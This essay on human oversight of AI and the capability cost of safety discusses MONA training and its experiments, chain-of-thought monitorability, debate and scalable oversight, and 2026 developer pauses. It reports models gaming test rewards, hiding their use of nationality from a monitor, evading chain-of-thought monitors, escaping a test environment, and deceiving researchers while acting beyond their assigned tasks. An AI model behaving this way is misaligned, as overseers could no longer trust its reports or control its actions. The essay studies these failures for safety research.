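$$r(s_t,a_t)+\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{j>t}\gamma^{\,j-t}\,r(s_j,a_j)\Big]$$

MONA drops the sum and puts an overseer's forecast in its place:

$$r(s_t,a_t)+r^A(s_t,a_t)$$

After each action, the overseer scores how useful it seems for the rest of the task, without seeing what it leads to. Training adjusts the agent's choice of that action using only this score and the immediate reward. Later scores and rewards don't change the value of earlier actions. The agent can still learn long plans, but only by taking steps that the overseer expects to be useful.

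In one experiment, a language model wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. Another model scored the tests for correctness but not for thoroughness. Suppose easy and thorough tests both earn 0.1, and the model's code then passes all the easy tests but only 60% of the thorough ones. Ordinary training adds the two scores, giving 1.1 for easy tests and 0.7 for thorough ones, so it favours easy tests. MONA leaves the code's score out of the reward for writing tests, so both kinds earn 0.1 and easier tests bring no extra reward.

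The results matched this reasoning. The model with ordinary training earned more of the measured reward than the MONA model but did worse on separate, high-quality tests, even though each step was scored the same way for both models. To leave room for improvement, Farquhar and colleagues had told the model to act as a bad programmer, which may have affected how it learned.

In another experiment, a model summarised loan applications and then decided on each loan using only its summary, with a monitor penalising any mention of nationality. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the correct decision, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time. With ordinary training, the model scored higher than it could have without using nationality. Its summaries avoided the penalty, but changing only the nationality in an application changed its decisions.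 The MONA model scored about as well as possible without nationality, and the same change didn't affect its decisions. In one run, the researchers accidentally rewarded mentions of nationality instead of penalising them, and the results were similar, so the penalty doesn't seem to have caused the concealment.

The third setting was a grid world where an agent could push a box in front of a camera and then collect the reward twice. Agents that planned further ahead were more likely to find this trick. When the researchers added random errors to the overseer's approval, an agent trained one step at a time could fail the task completely. Letting it look a few steps further ahead restored good performance, and even with large errors, some range of planning lengths avoided the trick. Designers can therefore choose a planning length between those of MONA and ordinary training, although these were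 small tests with two steps or a simple grid.

### What the overseer can't foresee

The same feature of MONA that provides its protection also limits its performance. In the second game of AlphaGo's 2016 match against Lee Sedol, the program's 37th move looked like a blunder to top players but turned out to be brilliant. An overseer who scored it in advance would probably have marked it down, and under MONA the later win could not have corrected that score. Silver and Sutton call this prejudgement, and Farquhar and colleagues accept the limit it puts on performance in exchange for plans that people can understand.

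An agent's best possible performance can still exceed its overseer's. Suppose an expert correctly estimates how well they would do after each possible action. An agent that always picks the action with the highest estimate does at least as well as the expert, because it never picks an action the expert rates below their own choice. If the estimates were instead of the best result achievable after each action, the agent would be optimal. Farquhar and colleagues prove both results, assuming training works perfectly.

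They describe the approval as a kind of reward shaping. Unlike in potential-based shaping, however, no later reward can correct an error in the approval, so the error does lasting damage unless the overseer notices it.

Cheap step scores that come from sampled results, such as Math-Shepherd's, are also unsuitable here. When Farquhar and colleagues based the approval on how a fixed copy of the model would finish the loan task, the model again learned to use nationality. The overseer can be a person or another model, but has to judge from the plan itself. Farquhar and colleagues expect this to be easier than making the plan, and suggest dividing the task into the largest steps that the overseer can judge accurately.

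MONA also doesn't prevent exploits that fit within one step, such as code that lists the expected test answers. Farquhar and colleagues did not recommend it for the systems of early 2025, whose faults they thought developers could still detect and correct. They meant it for future systems whose plans people can't reliably evaluate, where losing an occasional brilliant move may matter less than avoiding a harmful one.

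### Leaving the reasoning ungraded

Many language models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer or act. People or other models can read it for signs of misbehaviour. Penalising undesirable reasoning in this text can hide that reasoning without removing the behaviour. Developers who want to use the chain of thought as evidence therefore have a reason not to train on it, even though grading it would seem a natural extension of process supervision, which rewards sound reasoning.

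OpenAI's stated policy is not to have graders score the chain of thought directly when it trains reasoning models with reinforcement learning. It later found that it had accidentally done so in some training runs. In *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, the safety organisation Redwood Research examined OpenAI's evidence that this had not damaged its ability to monitor the models, and mostly agreed with OpenAI's analysis.

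Leaving the reasoning ungraded gives up some control over how it looks. R1-Zero's reasoning, for instance, was hard to read. Ungraded text also may not be a faithful record of the model's reasoning. Uesato and colleagues had already warned that most of that reasoning may take place inside the network and never appear in what the model writes.

Leaving the reasoning ungraded may not be enough to keep it informative. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published on 3 September with the release of GPT-6 Astra, reports that the new model's monitorability fell compared with GPT-5.6 Sol. Monitorability is how well someone watching a model, for example by reading its chain of thought, can predict what matters about its behaviour. Astra had more control over what it wrote in its chain of thought and was less likely to include incriminating information. OpenAI says its findings about evading monitors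 come largely from tests in which the model was told to evade them, but the model's system card, quoted in *Astra is hard to monitor*, also reports a decrease in monitorability in standard tests. OpenAI adds that Astra broke safety and security restrictions less often than Sol overall.

These reports don't establish why monitorability fell. An earlier OpenAI analysis, *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability*, found that reinforcement learning at the scale then in use did not seem to reduce it much. Network design could become another cause. Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new, more efficient AI architecture* (2026) describes how safety experts were alarmed by reports that Astra uses a looped transformer, which passes information through the same layers repeatedly. They worried less about Astra than about other companies taking the technique further, until models did all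 their reasoning in a form people can't read.

Developers can also get readable reasoning by using more computation instead of human labour. OpenAI found in an earlier analysis that a smaller model that reasons for longer can match a larger one that reasons briefly, and is easier to monitor. OpenAI calls the extra computation a "monitorability tax".

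## What does this mean for safety methods that rely on human oversight?

A developer that spends extra computation on readable reasoning has less left for making its model stronger, and a rival may not bother. The same worry applies to human oversight in general, meaning any arrangement in which people check and correct what an AI system does. As an argument, it runs:

1. Overseers can approve only behaviour that they can specify or judge.
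2. Some of the most useful behaviour is beyond what people can specify or judge.
3. Systems under oversight will therefore be weaker than systems without it.
4. Competition favours stronger systems.
5. So developers who keep up oversight will lose ground to those who don't.

Premise 1 is true of some methods, such as MONA, which would probably have trained AlphaGo not to play its 37th move. But an outcome reward lets a model find methods that nobody foresaw, as long as someone can check the result. A prohibition also leaves every other option available, so the hospital's scheduling assistant may still find a timetable that no administrator would have thought of.

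AlphaZero's chess suggests that premise 2 is true, but step 3 doesn't follow, because the excluded behaviour also has to be better than the best behaviour that overseers allow. How much performance the delivery robot lost by staying safe depended on whether it knew a good safe route. Step 3 also assumes that training without oversight would find the better behaviour, but R1-Zero, which learned with very little human judgement, was much worse than R1 at general requests.

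Premise 4 leaves out the possibility that customers may want oversight. A company that gives a model access to its accounts needs the model to stay within its instructions. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), accepts that commercial competition drives a race to the bottom, but thinks a "Race to the Top" can counteract it. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice attracted them to Anthropic, and says those companies then become much more interested in that practice. His evidence is his own experience, and he has a stake in the conclusion. He also concedes that the strategy works best for the leading company and that being ahead speeds up the whole field. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that rivals will copy the race to powerful AI along with the good practices.

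### Dials between safety and capability

In 2021 Steven Byrnes argued that any plan for safe AI will include "dials", settings that trade capability against safety. One is how much a system is tested before release, since testing takes staff, money and computation away from building the next model. Another is how much human approval it needs, because a system that waits for people to understand its plans works more slowly. A third is how much access it has to the internet, money and extra computers, which make it more useful but make failures harder to contain. A fourth is how cautiously it follows laws and customs, since a very cautious system will pass up some actions that would have turned out well.

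A list of examples can't prove that dials are inevitable. Some testing improves capability because developers learn how their system behaves, and the trade-off begins only with testing beyond that point. But developers could escape it completely only if they were certain either that their system was safe or that no further check could find a problem. In the second case, they might still have to withhold the system and lose the benefit of using it.

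Testing and human approval mainly add time and expense. A company could use both without changing the model, so they are weak evidence that guidance narrows what a system learns. Caution about laws and customs does restrict behaviour, and limits on internet access may too if they apply during training.

Byrnes wanted people to ask how much a safety proposal holds a system back, instead of rejecting any proposal that does so. He would first ask whether an unsafe system could carry out plans that a safe one never could, even with more time, money and computation. If so, he would ask whether the safe system would be too limited to help with safety research on more powerful AI. He would reject a proposal outright only if both answers were yes, because a limited system could still be worth having if it helped people build a better safe one.

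A simple calculation shows why a ceiling is so much worse than a finite cost. Suppose ability, on some scale, doubles every $T$ months, and oversight leaves a system with a fraction $f$ of the ability it would otherwise have. It is then behind by

$$\text{lag}=T\log_2\frac{1}{f}$$

If the doubling time $T$ is four months, a system that loses 10% of its ability is about 18 days behind one without that loss, and a system that loses half is four months behind. Either lag stays the same as both systems improve. If oversight instead imposes a fixed ceiling on ability, the lag grows by a month every month once the system reaches the ceiling.

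### Low cost or easy enforcement?

Koen Holtman replied to Byrnes that making non-compliance easy to detect matters more than keeping costs low. He argued that selfish companies in a race will avoid even cheap precautions, so laws or agreements have to force everyone to take them, which only works if outsiders can detect who isn't complying. Byrnes agreed that outsiders should be able to check a dial's setting, and added this to his post. But he still thought cost mattered, because more people will pay a tax of 0.1% than one of 80% under the same enforcement.

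Both points fit a simple model in which a company complies if

$$c<pF$$

where $c$ is the cost of complying, $p$ the chance that a regulator catches a violation and $F$ the penalty. With a cost of \$200 million, a penalty of \$1 billion and a 10% chance of detection, cheating is cheaper. Raising the chance to 30% would make compliance cheaper, and so would lowering the cost to \$50 million.

Events in 2026 suggest that governments can control releases more easily than research. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic suspended its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for several weeks to comply with US export controls, and that officials forced OpenAI to delay the full release of GPT-5.6. The same article quotes a letter in which staff at AI companies warned that the world lacks the tools to "deliberately pace frontier-wide progress". Anthropic and OpenAI have promised outside evaluators the same kind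 of access that employees have, which could make violations easier to detect. According to thezvi, neither has fully kept this promise, partly because they want to protect their intellectual property.

### How the cost might change as AI advances

The safety tax, the investment needed to keep a technology safe, may rise and then fall. On one account, it is fairly low for AI about as capable as people, because such systems have few ways to threaten humanity as a whole. It would peak with systems moderately more capable than people and be low again once the technology is mature and researchers know how to build systems that need little supervision.

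One reason is that AI may automate capability research before safety research. Researchers can use a test score to tell whether a model has become better at programming, but they have no equally simple way to tell whether it has become safer. If AI accelerated safety research first, the peak would be lower. All this is speculative, and nobody has measured such a curve.

Amodei has proposed that companies wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more powerful model to help develop the next one, which would give safety work time to catch up (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*). Anthropic says it will try a 14-day wait itself.

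### Helping people judge more than they could alone

If the peak comes when systems outperform people, human judgement will matter most at a stage when it is least adequate without help. In *AI alignment is a human problem*, Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues identify five bottlenecks: biased judgement, disagreement about values, limited attention, difficulty imagining what would have happened otherwise, and too little expertise to verify an answer. Research on scalable oversight, which looks for ways a weaker overseer can supervise a stronger system, mainly addresses limited attention and expertise.

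AI-assisted critique is the simplest method. One model writes an answer, another points out possible faults, and a person checks them. If the critic flags five steps in a 100-step proof, the person reads five steps closely instead of 100. But the person still has to recognise a real fault, and may never learn of one that the critic misses.

Developers already use automated fault-finding for security. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* reports that the company met its goal of having an internal method at least as good as hundreds of outside participants at finding ways around its filters against chemical and biological weapons. It met the goal on 6 October 2026, almost three months early. Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* reports that OpenAI used AI agents to attack its own training environments. The agents found vulnerabilities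 in almost every service that gave OpenAI's models limited internet access. These faults are fairly easy to confirm, because a filter either stops a request or lets it through, but a fault in a long-term research plan may be much harder to confirm.

In debate, two models argue for opposing answers and a human judge decides which is right. Suppose one model claims that a 1,000-line program has no security flaw. It divides the program into ten parts and defends each one. The other model picks the part where it sees a flaw, and they divide that part in the same way. After three rounds they disagree about a single line, and the judge has to read only that line. This works only if the judge can assess that line and the question divides into separate parts.

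In theory, if the number of rounds can grow polynomially with the size of the problem, debate lets a judge certify the answer to any problem in PSPACE, the very large class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) objects that being able to certify an answer doesn't explain how a model learns to produce it. The proof assumes ideal debaters and doesn't show whether training would create them.

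A dishonest debater might also divide a question so that its opponent knows there is a mistake somewhere but can't find it. Researchers call this an obfuscated argument. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) presents a protocol for problems that are stable enough, roughly those where small errors in human judgements don't change the answer. The protocol's guarantees hold in the worst case, while those of an earlier protocol held only on average. The paper also proves that improving on the new protocol would require further assumptions about the human judgements, so the theory still depends on what people can judge.

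Experiments have compared debate with consultancy, in which a single model argues for one answer. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) cites studies from 2023 and 2024 in which judges were less accurate under consultancy than under debate when the consultant had to defend the wrong answer half the time. With human consultants, many errors occurred because the consultant obscured the relevant evidence. This matters in practice because someone deciding whether to trust a chatbot's answer is usually in the same position as a judge in consultancy. The paper proposes accepting a claim only if it passes a series of checks, each with a limited chance of passing a false claim. If that chance is at most a half and the checks are independent, a false claim has less than a 1 in 1,000 chance of passing ten checks.

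In a setting closer to training, *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) tests whether debate helps a weaker judge give better reward labels to a stronger model's answers. It finds that debate helps, but also cites a less encouraging 2025 study by Engels and colleagues, which tested oversight in four games, including debate and a search for hidden flaws in code. For a given gap in skill, debate had the highest success rate, but success fell in every game as the overseen system became stronger. Engels and colleagues were interested in nested oversight, where each system supervises a somewhat stronger one and small failure rates add up along the chain. If each of five links works 90% of the time, independently of the others, the whole chain works only 59% of the time.

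Weak-to-strong training, which Burns and colleagues introduced in 2023, is meant to work even when the overseer gets some answers wrong. It trains a strong model on a weaker model's labels, in the hope that the strong model will learn the task without its teacher's mistakes. If the strong model already has the right concept from pretraining and the teacher's errors are random, that concept fits the labels better than any other simple rule. But, as with the chess imitator, the model will copy a mistake that the teacher always makes, such as trusting confident answers.

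*The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) analyses a simplified version mathematically. A learner starting from scratch needs a number of examples roughly proportional to $d$, the number of dimensions it has to search. If pretraining has concentrated the relevant knowledge in about $s$ dimensions, the learner needs roughly $s^{3/2}$ examples. If $d$ is a million and $s$ is 1,000, pretraining reduces the number of examples from a million to about 32,000, ignoring constant factors. Weak human labels may therefore be enough to bring out an ability that the model already has.

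The paper also notes Burns and colleagues' finding that training has to stop early, before the strong model starts copying the teacher's errors. In an experiment, researchers know the right answers and can see when that happens. On a task that nobody can judge, they would need other evidence to decide when to stop.

### Does specifying values have a ceiling of its own?

Better judges would not be enough if human values can't be put into a reward, a list of principles or a learned model of preferences. *The Specification Trap* argues that they can't, at least not in a way that stays reliable as systems gain abilities and autonomy. This would limit how reliable a system's values can be, not how capable the system can become. The paper's February 2026 version bases its argument on the gap between how people behave and how they ought to, the problem that a fixed specification goes out of date,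 and conflicts between values. It claims that values such as liberty and equality have no common scale, so no single ranking can represent them.

The paper argues that each problem blocks the solution to the others. For example, learning values from data requires people's choices to point to one consistent answer, but conflicts between values prevent this. Regular updates would not help, because each update would face the same problems and the system's use would keep changing the target.

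The arguments from the facts of behaviour and from conflicting values seem to prove too much, because they would also apply to people. A person's upbringing consists of facts about what others say and do, yet people learn to act morally. Anyone who acts has to choose between conflicting values, whether they learned those values from a list or through experience. Many safety rules also don't need a complete account of human values. For example, "Don't use accounts without permission" can be clear even if nobody can rank liberty against equality.

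The argument that a fixed specification goes out of date is more convincing. Suppose developers train a system to be transparent by having raters reward clear explanations. A more capable system might learn to give clear explanations that don't reflect how it reached its answer. If the raters can't tell these from accurate explanations, collecting more ratings won't correct the problem. This is a serious objection to relying on ratings, though developers could look for other evidence, such as whether an explanation predicts what the system does when its input changes.

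As an alternative, *The Specification Trap* proposes letting values develop through interaction. The paper concedes that people would still have to specify the architecture, training environment, objectives and criteria for success, and that checking the resulting values would be at least as hard. This approach replaces guidance about the content of values with guidance about how they form. The paper argues that researchers could study and manage the approach's risks, but offers no experiments to support this.

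### What developers did in 2026

Anthropic's policy somewhat supports the competition argument. In February 2026 the company dropped its pledge to pause development whenever it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported that it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor (*Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, 2026).

In August, however, Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that OpenAI had paused frontier training and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped its test environment. In September, OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. The model was expected to be much better at working without human help, but Gangwar (2026) reports in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* that it tried to deceive researchers and acted beyond its assigned tasks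 in internal tests. Such faults do more harm when a model works more independently, so greater ability did not automatically make a better product.

OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) puts the gap at nearly two months. OpenAI said the new model was its most capable for complex professional work and beat Anthropic's strongest Fable model on one test of such work, at a fraction of the cost. If so, OpenAI lost time and sales to the delay but did not end up with a weak model. The safety work may still have made GPT-6.2 less capable, since nobody outside OpenAI can compare it with what the company might have built otherwise.

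The length of a separate training pause is clearer. According to ANI's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, OpenAI restarted training on 1 October after 11 days. It restarted without internet access, which is one of Byrnes's dials. The lack of access could affect the model's abilities as well as training time, because the model can't practise on live websites.

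Anthropic announced its own delay on 30 November. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that the company moved the start of its next model's training from November to January and paused the general release of new frontier models. Nolan adds that the company is moving more than 100 further employees from building models to safety and security, and may extend the delay. If ability doubles every four months, falling six weeks behind means having about 21% less of it. Amodei called earlier setbacks "costly delays", but Anthropic's shares rose about 7% when the market opened after the announcement. One morning's trading is weak evidence that investors reward caution, especially because rumours of a breakthrough in defeating encryption had circulated over the weekend.

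OpenAI and Anthropic now want rules that would bind their competitors too. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, talked to staff in September about a coordinated pause, though Siddiqui (2026) notes in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* that rivals may struggle to agree on one. Anthropic plans to publish a policy framework on the pace of development by 15 January 2027 (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027*, 2026).

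OpenAI went further in an essay on 30 November, summarised in The Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4* (2026). It said its September pause had "a real competitive cost", and that shared standards would keep cautious developers from falling behind. It also proposed limiting how far AI exceeds human intelligence, because people might be unable to control even a well-aligned system if they can't understand it. These limits could loosen as safety methods improve, and OpenAI would base the first threshold mainly on whether people can still monitor the models. In effect, it accepts that human oversight may require limits on capability, and wants them to apply to all developers.
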